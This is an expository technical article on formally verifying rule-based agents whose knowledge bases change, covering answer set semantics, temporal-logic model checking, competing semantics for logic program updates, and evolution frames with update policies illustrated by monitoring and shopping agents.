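# Verifying Rule-Based Agents Whose Knowledge Changes: Avoiding Undesired States and Reaching Goals

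## What does it mean to verify an agent whose knowledge changes?

A rule-based agent is a program that draws conclusions from its knowledge base, a stored set of facts and if-then rules. Verifying such an agent means proving in advance that it will meet a requirement, such as never entering an undesired state or always reaching a goal. If the knowledge base is fixed, this mostly requires computing what follows from the rules. Verification is much harder when the agent keeps receiving new facts and rules while it runs, because each addition can change its conclusions, and the requirement must hold for every possible sequence of additions, including endless ones.

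The subject draws on older research in logic programming, which describes what an agent believes, and in model checking, which describes what holds over time and is used to find errors in hardware and software designs. In the early 2000s, Eiter, Fink and colleagues combined the two in *Reasoning about Evolving Nonmonotonic Knowledge Bases*. Earlier work could determine whether a fact is true after a given list of updates, and Eiter and colleagues extended the question to cover possible further updates.

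### An agent with one rule

Take an agent that watches over a building. Its knowledge base consists of a single rule:

safe ← not alarm

The agent receives reports from sensors and staff and adds their contents to its knowledge base. Could any sequence of reports lead it to believe both "safe" and "alarm"?

The part of a rule to the left of the arrow is its head and the part to the right is its body. The head holds if everything in the body holds. A fact is a rule with an empty body, such as plain alarm. In general a rule has the form

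L₀ ← L₁, …, Lₘ, not Lₘ₊₁, …, not Lₙ

where each L is a literal, meaning either an atom such as alarm or an atom with the sign ¬ in front. A finite set of such rules is an extended logic program.

The form allows two kinds of negation. Default negation, written `not alarm`, holds when the agent cannot derive `alarm`. Strong negation, written `¬alarm`, holds only when the agent derives that there is no alarm. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991) added strong negation in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases* because logic programs until then could not deal directly with incomplete information.

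*Answer Set Programming*, a 2009 primer by Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner, illustrates the difference with an example from John McCarthy. An agent at a railway crossing that follows the rule "walk if not train_approaches" walks whenever it has no information about a train, even if it has failed to notice one. If its rule is instead "walk if ¬train_approaches", it walks only once it can prove that no train is coming. The monitoring agent's rule is of the first kind, so it reaches the same conclusion when a sensor is dead as when the building is quiet.

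### Computing what the agent believes

Default negation brings in a circularity. To apply the rule one has to know that alarm is not derivable, and that depends on what all the rules together derive. Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (1988), dealt with this by guessing and checking. Guess a set M of atoms, and simplify the program on the assumption that M is exactly what holds:

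1. Delete every rule whose body contains not a for some a in M.
2. Delete the remaining expressions of the form not a from the bodies of the other rules.

The remaining rules, called the reduct, contain no default negation, so we can start from the facts and apply the rules until nothing new appears. If the result is M, then M is an answer set, which is a view of the world that the program supports. To handle strong negation, we treat ¬a as a new atom and discard any set that contains both a and ¬a.

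For the monitoring agent, the guess `{safe}` does not contain `alarm`, so the first step deletes nothing. The second step removes `not alarm` from the rule's body, leaving the fact `safe`. The only consequence is `safe`, which matches the guess, so `{safe}` is an answer set. The table shows the results for all four possible guesses, first for the rule alone and then for the rule together with the fact `alarm`.

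| Guess | Left of the rule in the reduct | What follows from the rule alone | What follows after adding alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | safe | {safe} | {safe, alarm} |
| {safe} | safe | {safe}: answer set | {safe, alarm} |
| {alarm} | nothing | ∅ | {alarm}: answer set |
| {safe, alarm} | nothing | ∅ | {alarm} |

Each of the two programs has exactly one answer set, but other programs have several or none. The program with the rules p ← not q and q ← not p has two answer sets, {p} and {q}, while the program with the single rule p ← not p has none. Gelfond and Lifschitz interpret each answer set as a set of beliefs that a rational agent might hold, given the program as its premises. When there are several answer sets, a cautious agent's belief set contains only what they all share. With the two-rule program, the agent therefore believes neither p nor q.

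### Why a test today says little about tomorrow

The last column of the table shows the main difficulty of the subject. After the report, safe is no longer in the agent's belief set, even though the agent learned something and forgot nothing. Reasoning is nonmonotonic when adding a premise can remove a conclusion. This never happens in classical logic, where whatever follows from some premises still follows when more are added. *Origins of Answer-Set Programming* (Marek, Niemelä and Truszczyński, 2011) traces the interest in nonmonotonic reasoning to the observation that an agent's information nearly always has gaps. The agent has to fill them with assumptions that usually hold, and it must be able to withdraw those assumptions later. Three papers in a 1980 double issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* launched the field, and answer sets grew out of it.

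This flexibility makes the agent harder to verify. Suppose an agent only ever adds facts, and only finitely many facts could arrive. In classical logic, it would be enough to add all the facts at once and check for undesired conclusions, because anything that follows from a smaller knowledge base also follows from the largest one. For the monitoring agent, this test gives the wrong answer. Suppose reports can contain smoke or alarm, and the undesired state is believing both safe and smoke. Given both facts, the agent believes smoke and alarm but not safe, so the test passes. But after a report of smoke alone, the agent believes both safe and smoke, which is the undesired state.

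Nor can a tester skip the reports that merely confirm what the agent already believes. The primer by Eiter and colleagues contains a neat counterexample with four rules:

b ← not c

c ← not b

a ← not a

a ← b

The only answer set is {a, b}, because the third rule excludes any answer set in which a has no other support, and the only other support is b. Adding a as a fact means that a no longer depends on b, so {a, c} becomes a second answer set. The agent then stops believing b because it received confirmation of a, which it already believed.

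### A graph of all possible futures

If testing single knowledge bases is not enough, verification needs an object that contains all of them. An event is the finite set of rules or facts that the agent receives at one step, and the agent's event class is the set of all events it may receive. The agent's knowledge state consists of its initial knowledge base and the events so far. The transition graph has a node for every knowledge state, labeled with what the agent believes in that state, and an arrow from each node to every node that one more event can produce.

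Let the monitoring agent's event class contain two events, {alarm} and the empty event ∅, which reports nothing. There are two possible knowledge states after one event and 1,024 after ten, and the graph is infinite. But this graph can be reduced by hand to two nodes, because all knowledge states without an alarm report have the same beliefs and possible futures, and so do all those with one. At the first node, quiet, the agent believes safe. The empty event leads back to quiet, and {alarm} leads to the second node, alerted. There the agent believes alarm, and every further event leads back to alerted. Not every agent's graph can be reduced this easily.

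A path follows the arrows forever and represents one complete future. Computer scientists use temporal logic to state requirements about paths. The relevant version here is computation tree logic. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla gave an efficient checking procedure for it in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (1986). Its formulas pair an operator that selects futures (A or E) with one that selects moments along a future (X, U, F or G). The sign ∧ means "and". The sign ∼ means "it is not the case that" and is distinct from the two negations inside rules.

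| Operator | Reading | Example at the node quiet | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | on all futures | AG ∼(safe ∧ alarm): the agent never believes both | true |
| E | on some future | EG safe: the agent may go on believing safe forever | true |
| X | at the next step | EX alarm: the very next event may bring an alarm | true |
| U | until | E(safe U alarm): the agent may believe safe up to the moment of an alarm | true |
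| F | eventually | AF alarm: an alarm comes sooner or later, on every future | false |
| G | always | AG safe: the agent believes safe at all times, whatever happens | false |

The first row answers the opening question for this event class. Model checking means deciding by algorithm whether a transition graph satisfies a temporal formula. Clarke and colleagues' procedure goes through the parts of the formula from shortest to longest and marks each node with the parts that are true there. For the first row, no node is marked with both safe and alarm, so no path can lead to one. If a requirement fails, a model checker can produce a counterexample, an execution that shows the fault. *Model Checking*, the Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, presents counterexamples as a central part of the method.

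Eiter, Fink and colleagues built a logic of this kind, EKBL, for evolving knowledge bases.

### Avoiding and reaching

Two kinds of requirement recur throughout the subject. An avoidance property, written AG ∼b, requires that an undesired state never occurs in any possible future. A goal property, written AF g, requires that every possible future eventually reaches a desired state. These correspond to safety and liveness in program verification, which *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) distinguishes precisely.

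When a run of the system violates a safety property, the "bad thing" happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later can repair it. A finite log is therefore enough to show that an agent broke a rule against believing safe and alarm at once. No finite log can refute a liveness property, because the "good thing" may still come later. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of runs is the combination of one safety property and one liveness property. For example, the "until" formula safe U alarm combines the safety property that safe does not lapse before the alarm with the liveness property that the alarm eventually comes.

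Goal properties are the harder of the two to guarantee because they usually depend on the environment. Suppose the building's owner has scheduled a drill and wants a guarantee that the agent will at some point believe alarm. The table shows that AF alarm is false. The counterexample is an endless loop at quiet, in which the agent receives one empty report after another. This failure comes from the environment, not the agent's rules. Clarke and colleagues found the same problem with message channels, where a sender may transmit forever without any message getting through. They solved it by considering only fair paths, on which chosen conditions hold infinitely often. Such a guarantee is only as reliable as the assumption that real futures are fair.

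Avoidance properties need no such assumption, but verifying that an agent is useful requires checking goals as well. An agent that ignores every report and never concludes anything would satisfy every avoidance property, a point that the newsletter Computer Things makes about systems in general.

### What a guarantee consists of

Any guarantee about an agent whose knowledge changes is a claim that a property holds for a model of the agent, given a set of events that may arrive. Changing the property, the model, or the set of events can change whether the claim is true.

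The property AG ∼(safe ∧ alarm) can fail if the event class is larger. Suppose that, besides alarms and empty reports, the agent can receive the fact patrol, meaning that a guard is on site, and the rule safe ← patrol, which a well-meaning manager might send. Once the agent has received {alarm}, {patrol} and {safe ← patrol}, in any order, its only answer set is {alarm, patrol, safe}, which violates the property. The original rule no longer yields safe, but the manager's rule does. No single report or pair of these reports has this effect, so testing every pair would not reveal the violation.

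If the event class stays the larger one but the agent accepts only facts from reports and refuses rules, the manager's rule never enters the knowledge base and the property holds again. The model therefore has to include both the initial rules and the agent's update policy, which determines what to change when an event arrives. It must also specify what the agent believes when new information contradicts old, for instance when ¬alarm arrives after alarm.

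### How hard the question can be

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. The discussion below uses six of its terms.

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in time bounded by a polynomial in the input size.
- NP contains the problems where every "yes" has a short proof that one can check in polynomial time, such as whether a program without variables has an answer set: the answer set itself is the proof.
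- coNP is the mirror image, where every "no" has such a proof; whether an agent believes a given literal belongs here for programs without variables, because one answer set that lacks the literal refutes the belief.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long.
- EXPSPACE allows an exponential amount of memory.
- An undecidable problem is one for which no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, however much time and memory it has.

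A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Deciding whether a program without variables has an answer set is NP-complete. The primer by Eiter and colleagues also shows that variables make this problem exponentially harder, and that unrestricted function symbols, which let a program build ever larger terms, make it undecidable.

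For agents that evolve, Eiter, Fink and colleagues found that it is undecidable in general whether a given temporal formula holds in a given knowledge state. Under suitable restrictions the problem becomes decidable, with complexity ranging from PSPACE to 2-EXPSPACE, which allows doubly exponential memory. The procedure of Clarke and colleagues takes time proportional only to the length of the formula times the size of the graph, but it requires a finished, finite graph, which an agent's designer must first build from rules. With one node for each combination of facts received, twenty possible facts already produce more than a million nodes.

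## What does the agent believe after a new rule contradicts an old one?

Suppose a guard reports ¬alarm to the monitoring agent and, an hour later, a detector reports alarm. If the agent puts both facts into one program with its rule safe ← not alarm, the program has no answer set, because no consistent set contains both facts. The sensible reading is that there was no alarm when the guard reported, but there is one now. To reach it, the agent must keep track of the order in which information arrived. Its knowledge is then an update program, a sequence (P₀, P₁, …, Pₙ) of logic programs in which later programs take precedence over earlier ones.

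An update semantics determines the answer sets of such a sequence. Researchers have proposed many, and *A Brief History of Updates of Answer-Set Programs* (Leite and Slota, 2022) shows that they give different results even on very small examples.

### Why the classical methods transfer poorly

Logicians had already studied how to change a set of beliefs in classical logic. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published postulates for belief revision in 1985, and Katsuno and Mendelzon did so for belief update in 1991. Revision corrects beliefs about a world that has stayed the same, as when a technician finds that a detector was miswired. Update records that the world itself has changed, as when a fire starts.

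The best-known update method, due to Winslett, treats each model of the knowledge base as a possible state of the world and changes each one as little as possible to make the new information true. In 1996 Alferes and Pereira applied this idea to the answer sets of logic programs. Before any report, the monitoring agent's answer set is {safe}, and the smallest change that makes alarm true gives {safe, alarm}, which is the undesired state. The agent still believes safe because the report does not mention it, even though the agent's only reason for believing safe is gone. In Leite and Slota's example, an agent plans to eat at a restaurant because it has money, and it still plans to eat there after a thief takes the money.

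An answer set records what holds but not why, so a method that uses only answer sets cannot withdraw a conclusion when its justification disappears.

The general postulates do not transfer well either. In *On Properties of Update Sequences Based on Causal Rejection*, Eiter, Fink and colleagues adapted eleven requirements from the two traditions to their own semantics for logic programs and found that seven fail. One of the seven is that learning something the agent already believes should not change its beliefs. In the earlier four-rule program, confirming a makes the agent lose its belief in b, so default negation alone can violate this requirement.

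Another requirement that fails is that knowledge bases with the same beliefs should respond to the same new information in the same way. The programs {p ←, q ←} and {p ← q, q ←} both have the single answer set {p, q}. If q turns out to be false, an agent with the first program should keep p, which is an independent fact, while an agent with the second should give p up because it inferred p from q. Violating the requirement seems better in this case.

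### Causal rejection

In 1998 Leite and Pereira proposed applying inertia to the rules rather than to the answer sets. Under their principle of causal rejection, a newer rule cancels an older one if their heads are opposite and both bodies hold. All other rules stay in force. Judges do something similar when a later law overrides an earlier one. Leite and Slota give the example of a regulation that lets institutions sign small contracts without a public offer, followed by one that forbids publicly funded foundations from doing so if they are missing a tax return. Deleting the older regulation would be a mistake because it still applies to everyone else.

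Whether a body holds depends on what the agent believes, which in turn depends on which rules survive. The way out is again to guess and check. Write H(r) for the head of a rule r and B(r) for its body. Given a guess S, we compute the rejection set backwards from the newest program:

- Rejₙ(S) = ∅, so every rule in the newest program survives.
- For i < n, Rejᵢ(S) contains each rule r in Pᵢ for which some later program Pⱼ has a rule r′ outside Rejⱼ(S) with H(r′) = ¬H(r), where B(r) and B(r′) both hold in S.

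The guess S is an update answer set if it is an answer set of the program that contains all the surviving rules. For a sequence of length one, this gives the ordinary answer sets.

Eiter and colleagues illustrate the definition with P₀ = {b ← not a, a ←}, P₁ = {¬a ←, c ←} and P₂ = {¬c ←}.

| Sequence | Update answer set | Rejected rules |
|---|---|---|
| (P₀) | {a} | none |
| (P₀, P₁) | {¬a, b, c} | a ← |
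| (P₀, P₁, P₂) | {¬a, b, ¬c} | a ←, c ← |

We can check the second row with the guess {¬a, b, c}. The facts a and ¬a have opposite heads, and their empty bodies hold trivially, so the newer fact ¬a rejects a. The remaining rules are b ← not a, ¬a ← and c ←. Because the guess does not contain a, the reduct turns b ← not a into the fact b. The reduct's facts are then ¬a, b and c, which match the guess. The agent now believes b even though no update contained b, and minimally changing the old answer set {a} would not have added this belief.

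Rejection is also reversible. In another example from Eiter and colleagues, an agent believes that the television is on, then learns that the power has failed and receives a rule that the television is off during a power failure. The newer rule rejects the fact tv_on. When the agent later learns that the power failure is over, the body of the rejecting rule is no longer true, and the agent believes tv_on again without being told it a second time. The agent must keep the rules that it currently rejects because its current beliefs alone do not determine what it will believe next.

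Causal rejection only handles conflicts between rules with opposite heads. Suppose the agent has the rule `fault ← alarm, not fault` and then receives the fact `alarm`. As with `p ← not p`, the program now has no answer set, and no rule with an opposite head can resolve the problem. The belief set therefore contains everything, including every undesired state.

### A tautology that makes the agent forget an alarm

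Return to the guard and the detector. The update program is

P₀ = {safe ← not alarm}, P₁ = {¬alarm ←}, P₂ = {alarm ←}.

Its only update answer set is {alarm}, as it should be. Now the agent receives P₃ = {¬alarm ← ¬alarm}. This rule means that if there is no alarm, then there is no alarm, which is a tautology. It adds no information about the building, so the agent's beliefs should not change.

Under the first guess, {alarm}, the tautology's body is false, so the tautology rejects nothing. The fact alarm rejects the older ¬alarm, and the surviving rules yield {alarm}, so {alarm} is still an update answer set.

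The guess {¬alarm, safe} is a second update answer set. Under this guess, the tautology's body is true and its head contradicts alarm, so the tautology rejects the detector's report. A rejected rule cannot reject other rules, so the guard's old report ¬alarm remains. The remaining rules are safe ← not alarm, ¬alarm ← and the tautology, and they yield {¬alarm, safe}.

The agent believes only what the two sets share, which is nothing. It has lost its belief in the alarm.

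Eiter and colleagues knew of this effect and gave a counterexample of the same form, but they consider tautologies rare in practice and easy to remove. Rarity does not help verification, because a requirement must hold for every sequence of events in the event class. Leite and Slota object that removing tautologies is not enough, because circular rules can have the same effect when none of them is a tautology. For instance, suppose the agent receives ¬alarm ← quiet instead of the tautology and later, in a separate report, quiet ← ¬alarm. After the first rule, the agent still believes alarm. After the second, {¬alarm, quiet, safe} becomes an update answer set alongside {alarm}, so the agent loses that belief, as it did with the tautology. A filter that checks each incoming rule separately would accept both.

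### Dynamic stable models

Alferes and colleagues had developed a different semantics, dynamic stable models, for programs that allow default negation in heads but have no strong negation. In these programs, a rule with the head `not a` is a reason for `a` to stop holding, but doesn't assert that `a` is false.

Leite shows why this is useful with a variant of the railway-crossing example. The agent crosses if it can prove `¬train`, waits if it can prove `train`, and listens if it can prove neither. After a train has passed, the update `¬train` would make the agent cross even if another train is coming. The update `not train` only removes the old evidence of a train, so the agent listens.

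In this semantics a guess S contains, for every atom a, either a or not a, and we treat not a as if it were another atom. Two sets depend on the guess:

- Rejected(S) contains each rule for which some later rule has the opposite head (a against not a), with both bodies true in S. The later rule counts even if something else rejects it.
- Defaults(S) contains not a for each atom a that is not the head of any rule with a true body. Rejected rules count here too.

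S is a dynamic stable model if it is exactly what follows from the rules outside Rejected(S) together with Defaults(S).

To run the alarm example, we replace ¬alarm with not alarm throughout, which gives the sequence {safe ← not alarm}, {not alarm ←}, {alarm ←}, {not alarm ← not alarm}.

Under the guess {alarm, not safe}, the detector's fact rejects the guard's. The tautology rejects nothing because its body is false. Defaults(S) contains not safe because the only rule for safe has a false body. The result is {alarm, not safe}, the same as the guess, so the guess is a dynamic stable model.

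Under the guess {not alarm, safe}, the tautology rejects the detector's fact. Although rejected, the detector's fact still rejects the guard's fact. Defaults(S) does not contain not alarm, because the rule alarm ← has an empty body, which counts as true. The remaining rules are safe ← not alarm and not alarm ← not alarm. Nothing follows from them, so the guess fails. The other two guesses also fail, and the agent keeps its belief in the alarm.

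Both departures from update answer sets are necessary here. If rejected rules could not reject other rules, the guard's report would remain in force and yield *not alarm*. If the agent could assume *not alarm* by default, *not alarm* would hold without the report.

After a suitable translation, every dynamic stable model corresponds to an update answer set, but some update answer sets rest on circular reasoning that dynamic stable models exclude. Eiter and colleagues first reported that the two semantics were equivalent in general, which many examples seemed to confirm, but later corrected this.

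Replacing ¬alarm with not alarm is important. One way to add strong negation to dynamic stable models is to include the rules not a ← ¬a and not ¬a ← a for every atom a in each program of the sequence. Slota, Baláž and Leite (2014) point out in *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates (Extended Version)* that even an empty update can then change the result. If the monitoring agent receives an empty report after the alarm, the newest program contains only these added rules. Under the guess that ¬alarm and safe hold, the rule not alarm ← ¬alarm rejects the detector's fact. The guard's ¬alarm survives because the only kind of rule that could reject it, not ¬alarm ← alarm, has a false body, so the agent would stop believing there is an alarm after a report that contained no new information.

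### The refined semantics

Dynamic stable models have their own difficulty with tautologies. The program {a ←, not a ←} contradicts itself and has no dynamic stable model. Updating it with the tautology not a ← not a adds no information, yet it resolves the contradiction in favour of not a. Under the guess {not a}, the tautology rejects the fact a and no later rule rejects the fact not a, so {not a} is a dynamic stable model.

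The initial program need not be contradictory for something like this to happen. Slota and colleagues use these rules:

day ← not night

night ← not day

stars ← night, not cloudy

not stars ←

The agent believes that it is day, because night would make it derive stars, which contradicts the last rule. Adding the tautology stars ← stars makes the guess with night and stars a dynamic stable model too, because in that model the tautology rejects the rule against stars. The agent then no longer believes that it is day.

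In 2005 Alferes, Banti, Brogi and Leite fixed this by changing the definition slightly so that a rule can also reject rules in its own program, not only in earlier ones. In the contradictory program, the facts a and not a now reject each other. Under the guess {not a}, only the tautology remains, and the guess fails because nothing follows from it. The guess {a} fails in the same way, so the program stays contradictory, as it was before the update. The table compares the three semantics. Its first column of results uses "¬" for negation, and the other two use "not".

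| Update program | Update answer sets | Dynamic stable models | Refined semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard, then detector | {alarm} | {alarm, not safe} | {alarm, not safe} |
| The same, then the tautology | {alarm} and {¬alarm, safe} | {alarm, not safe} | {alarm, not safe} |
| Contradictory facts about a | none | none | none |
| The same, then the tautology | {¬a} | {not a} | none |

Leite and Slota call the change "a technical trick with little correspondence to any intuition". An equivalent definition by Banti and colleagues explains better why it works, because it rules out circular reasons both for believing an atom and for rejecting a rule. It requires a numbering of the atoms under which every true atom has a surviving rule whose head has a higher number than anything in its body. A rule may reject another only if its own head also has a higher number than anything in its body. A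 tautology never meets this condition, since its head would need a higher number than itself. The rules stars ← venus and venus ← stars cannot both meet it either.

Among the semantics that work directly on the rules, Leite and Slota find that only the refined one is unaffected by tautological updates. But it leaves some contradictions in place until a relevant update arrives, and one might prefer an agent that recovers without one. Sakama and Inoue proposed a semantics that does this by keeping as many old rules as possible while ensuring that an answer set exists. Leite and Slota reply that this is revision rather than update. If a program describes a chessboard puzzle in which two queens already attack each other, learning that nobody has moved a piece should not produce a solution. This seems right for puzzles, but I'm less sure about an agent in operation. An agent without an answer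 set believes everything, so its designer may want it to recover even at the risk of discarding the wrong rule.

Strong negation also causes problems here. Suppose two sensors report p and ¬p, and a technician resets the first one with the update not p. The agent should then believe ¬p. Slota and colleagues show that even Leite's more careful translation of strong negation yields no answer set. They therefore extended the refined semantics to treat strong and default negation directly, and under this version the agent does believe ¬p.

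### Updating the meaning instead of the rules

All semantics based on causal rejection depend on how the rules are written. An alternative approach tries to update a program's meaning, as the classical methods do, but uses a richer notion of meaning than the program's answer sets.

This notion is the SE-model. An SE-model of a program P is a pair (I, J) of sets of atoms with I ⊆ J, where J satisfies P and I satisfies the reduct of P relative to J. The answer sets can be read off: J is an answer set exactly when (J, J) is an SE-model and no (I, J) with a smaller I is one. SE-models also capture how a program behaves inside a larger one. Two programs have the same SE-models exactly when adding the same rules to both always gives the same answer sets. Logicians call such programs strongly equivalent. (Strong equivalence of knowledge states is a separate notion, which concerns later events that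 may override rules as well as add them.)

Adding rules can only remove SE-models, so SE-models behave monotonically and the classical postulates apply again. Delgrande and colleagues used SE-models for revision. *The Rise and Fall of Semantic Rule Updates Based on SE-Models* (Slota and Leite, 2013) does the same for update and characterises all the operators that satisfy the adapted postulates. Every pair (I, J) is an SE-model of a tautology, so under these update operators a tautology cannot change the program's meaning, and no one has to examine circular rules case by case.

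The same paper then gives a strong argument against the approach. Consider again the programs {p ←, q ←} and {p ← q, q ←}. Both have exactly one SE-model, ({p, q}, {p, q}), so an operator that works on SE-models must treat them alike. Now update both with not q. Three expectations collide:

- Syntax independence: strongly equivalent programs give strongly equivalent results after the same update.
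- Fact update: when facts update facts, the newer ones win and the rest stay, so the first program must yield {p}.
- Support: every true atom is the head of some rule, old or new, whose body is true.

Syntax independence requires the second program to yield {p} too. But its only rule for p has the body q, which is now false, so p has no support. Slota and Leite conclude that no operator can meet all three expectations. The argument also covers the revision operators of Delgrande and colleagues, which satisfy syntax independence.

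For a monitoring agent, I would give up syntax independence first, because an agent that believes something without any rule to justify it is hard to predict and harder to repair. As a compromise, Binnewies and colleagues kept the semantic approach, with SE-models as the underlying notion of meaning, but defined operators that preserve the rules and respect support.

Slota and Leite (2017), in *Exception-Based Knowledge Updates*, replaced SE-models with a finer notion of model. They represent a program by a separate set of models for each of its rules, so that p ← and p ← q remain distinct. An update then adds exceptions to the older rules. Some of the resulting operators respect support and fact update, ignore tautologies, and treat two programs alike whenever their rules have the same models. On programs without tautologies, however, these operators coincide with the earliest causal rejection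 semantics, which has trouble with loops. For example, if an agent believes p and q and then receives not p ← not q and not q ← not p, it may drop both beliefs in one of its answer sets, each because the other is absent. It is an open question whether this approach can capture the refined semantics.

### What the choice means for a verdict

In Eiter and colleagues' formal model of an evolving agent, the designer chooses the operator that computes beliefs, and this choice can change whether a temporal formula is true. For example, suppose the monitoring agent starts just after the detector's report, and its event class contains only the empty event and the tautology about ¬alarm. Then AG alarm, which means that the agent believes in the alarm forever, is true under the refined semantics but false under update answer sets, where it has a counterexample of length one.

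The semantics can also disagree when no rules are circular. Suppose the agent first learns alarm and later receives the rule safe ← not alarm. Under all the causal rejection semantics, it believes alarm. Under a revision semantics that Delgrande proposed in 2010, the assumptions behind the newest rules take precedence over older facts, so the agent believes safe and gives up alarm. If a designer verifies the agent under one semantics and deploys it under the other, the proof may be correct but does not apply to the deployed agent.

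The risk is smaller within the causal rejection family. Leite and Slota report that the four main semantics coincide on acyclic programs, whose atoms can be numbered so that every rule's head has a higher number than everything in its body. If the initial rules and all the rules in the event class are acyclic when taken together, a verdict reached under one of the four semantics also holds under the other three. The monitoring agent meets this condition if its reports contain only facts.

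Even with circular rules, some verification results carry over between the two semantics. Every answer set under the refined semantics is also one under update answer sets, so an agent that uses the refined semantics believes at least as much. If the agent adds every event unchanged, whatever it currently believes, then an avoidance property AG ∼b that holds under the refined semantics also holds under update answer sets, and a goal property AF g that holds under update answer sets also holds under the refined semantics. Neither result follows if the agent's update policy depends on its current beliefs, because agents using the two semantics may then end up with different rules.

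## How does the agent decide what to change in its rules?

An update semantics computes what a given sequence of programs means, but it doesn't determine which programs are in the sequence. Suppose the building's manager sends the monitoring agent the rule safe ← patrol. The agent could add the rule, refuse it, add it only while believing there is no alarm, or add it and delete an older rule. The agent's update policy determines which of these it does, and causal rejection then determines what the agent believes.

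Eiter, Fink and colleagues explain in *Using Methods of Declarative Logic Programming for Intelligent Information Agents* that dynamic logic programming, the framework behind dynamic stable models, described how to perform an update but gave no way to make its content depend on conditions. Researchers later developed policy languages to fill this gap.

### The six parts of an evolution frame

Eiter and colleagues put everything that determines an agent's evolution into one structure, the evolution frame:

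EF = ⟨A, EC, AC, Π, ρ, Bel⟩

The table defines each part and fills it in for a monitoring agent that accepts facts and refuses rules.

| Part | Definition | Monitoring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet A | the finite vocabulary of all rules | safe, alarm, patrol |
| Event class EC | a nonempty collection of finite sets of rules | ∅, {alarm}, {patrol}, {safe ← patrol} |
| Update commands AC | names for the possible changes | insert(r) for every rule r |
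| Update policy Π | a function from a knowledge state and an event to a set of commands | Π(s, E) = {insert(r) : r ∈ E and r is a fact} |
| Realization assignment ρ | a function from a knowledge state and a set of commands to a sequence of programs | append a program that contains the inserted rules |
| Belief operator Bel | a function from a sequence of programs to a set of rules | everything that holds in all update answer sets |

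The commands are only names. The policy picks them and the realization assignment gives them an effect, which need not be the same in every frame. To carry out delete(r), an agent might remove r from its program, or it might keep r and add a newer rule that overrides it. The simplest realization works on a single program P(s), the one that the agent has in state s:

ρ±(s, A) = (P(s) ∪ {r : insert(r) ∈ A}) \ {r : delete(r) ∈ A}

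Here A is the set of commands. If A contains both insert(r) and delete(r), the updated program does not contain r, because the subtraction comes last. The formula does not ensure that the program stays consistent, and deleting a rule does not remove its conclusion if another rule also yields it.

The belief operator returns rules as well as literals. An agent believes a rule if, in every answer set, its head holds or its body does not. A fact is a rule with an empty body, so the agent believes it if it holds in every answer set.

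The simplest policy inserts every rule in every event. Under this policy, the evolution frames for update answer sets and dynamic stable models differ only in the belief operator and the kind of rules they allow. Eiter and colleagues also fit several other update methods into the scheme, and some of these need deletions. One is Sakama and Inoue's semantics, where there may be more than one way to keep as many old rules as possible. If the agent has the facts p and q and receives the rule ¬q ← p, it can keep either fact but not both. A policy has to return one set of commands, so the designer must add a selection function to choose between the options. If the designer does not know the selection function, they have to consider a separate evolution frame for each possible function.

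### From a knowledge state to a belief set

To find out what the agent believes in a knowledge state s = ⟨KB; E₁, …, Eₙ⟩, we first compile its initial knowledge base and events into a sequence of programs. Let s′ be the state just before the last event. Then

- comp(s) = ρ(s, ∅) if there has been no event yet;
- comp(s) = ρ(s′, Π(s′, Eₙ)) otherwise.

The policy takes the previous state and the newest event and returns commands, which the realization assignment carries out on the previous state. The belief set of s is then Bel(comp(s)).

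For example, suppose the monitoring agent receives the events {alarm}, {patrol} and {safe ← patrol}. Its policy yields no command for the third event, so the compiled sequence is ({safe ← not alarm}, {alarm}, {patrol}, ∅). With a policy that inserts everything, the same knowledge state compiles to a sequence that ends in {safe ← patrol}.

Both compilations are incremental, meaning each event appends one program to the previous state's sequence. The agent can therefore override old rules without losing them, but the sequence keeps growing. With ρ±, the agent has only one program at any time and keeps no record of what it deletes.

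A policy may also use the agent's beliefs in s′, which depend on the policy's earlier choices. The shopping agent of Eiter and colleagues uses such a policy.

### The shopping agent

This agent looks for shops that have a sale and queries their websites. It starts with the fact date(0) and three rules:

query(S) ← sale(S), up(S), not ¬query(S)

site_queried ← query(S)

notify ← not site_queried

By default, the agent queries every shop S that has a sale and whose site is up. If it queries no site, it concludes notify. An event can contain at most one new date. It can also contain facts up(S) or ¬up(S) about which sites are up, and announcements of the form sale(S) ← date(T), meaning that S has a sale on date T.

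The policy does the following:

1. It inserts all facts about dates and sites.
2. If the event announces a sale for date T, and T is not earlier than the date the agent currently believes, the policy inserts the announcement together with a note, track(S, T).
3. If the event contains a new date, the policy deletes the old one, along with all announcements and notes for the old date.

Suppose the agent uses ρ± and ordinary answer sets. It first hears that a bookshop's site is up and that the shop will have a sale on date 1. Then date 1 arrives.

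| Event | Commands | What the agent believes |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | none | date(0), notify |
| {up(books), sale(books) ← date(1)} | insert both rules and track(books, 1) | date(0), up(books), track(books, 1), notify |
| {date(1)} | insert date(1), delete date(0) | date(1), up(books), track(books, 1), sale(books), query(books), site_queried |

After the first event, the agent has the announcement but cannot conclude sale(books), because the announcement's body, date(1), does not hold yet. The second event makes date(1) hold, and query(books) and site_queried follow. The agent no longer believes notify, although the policy never deleted it. If date 2 comes next, the policy deletes date(1), the announcement and the note, and the agent believes notify again.

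Suppose that on date 1 the agent receives ¬up(books) instead. The policy inserts this fact but has no clause for deleting up(books). Under ρ±, the program then contains both facts and has no answer set, so the agent believes everything. Eiter and colleagues also allow a realization that produces a sequence of programs for this agent. With that realization, ¬up(books) rejects the older up(books) and the agent correctly believes sale(books) and notify, so whether the policy is adequate depends on the realization.

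Inconsistent beliefs also make the policy go wrong. An inconsistent agent believes everything, including every date and every note. When date 2 arrives, the third clause therefore deletes the announcements for all dates except date 2, including those for future sales. The agent remains inconsistent because the two facts about the bookshop are still there, and removing one of them later would not restore the lost announcements.

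The second clause has a milder flaw, because it compares a sale's date with the date the agent believed before the event. If the current date is 1 and one event contains both date(5) and a sale for date 3, the policy accepts the announcement although the sale is already over. The accepted rule has no effect on later queries as long as dates only increase, but the policy never deletes it.

### Languages for writing policies

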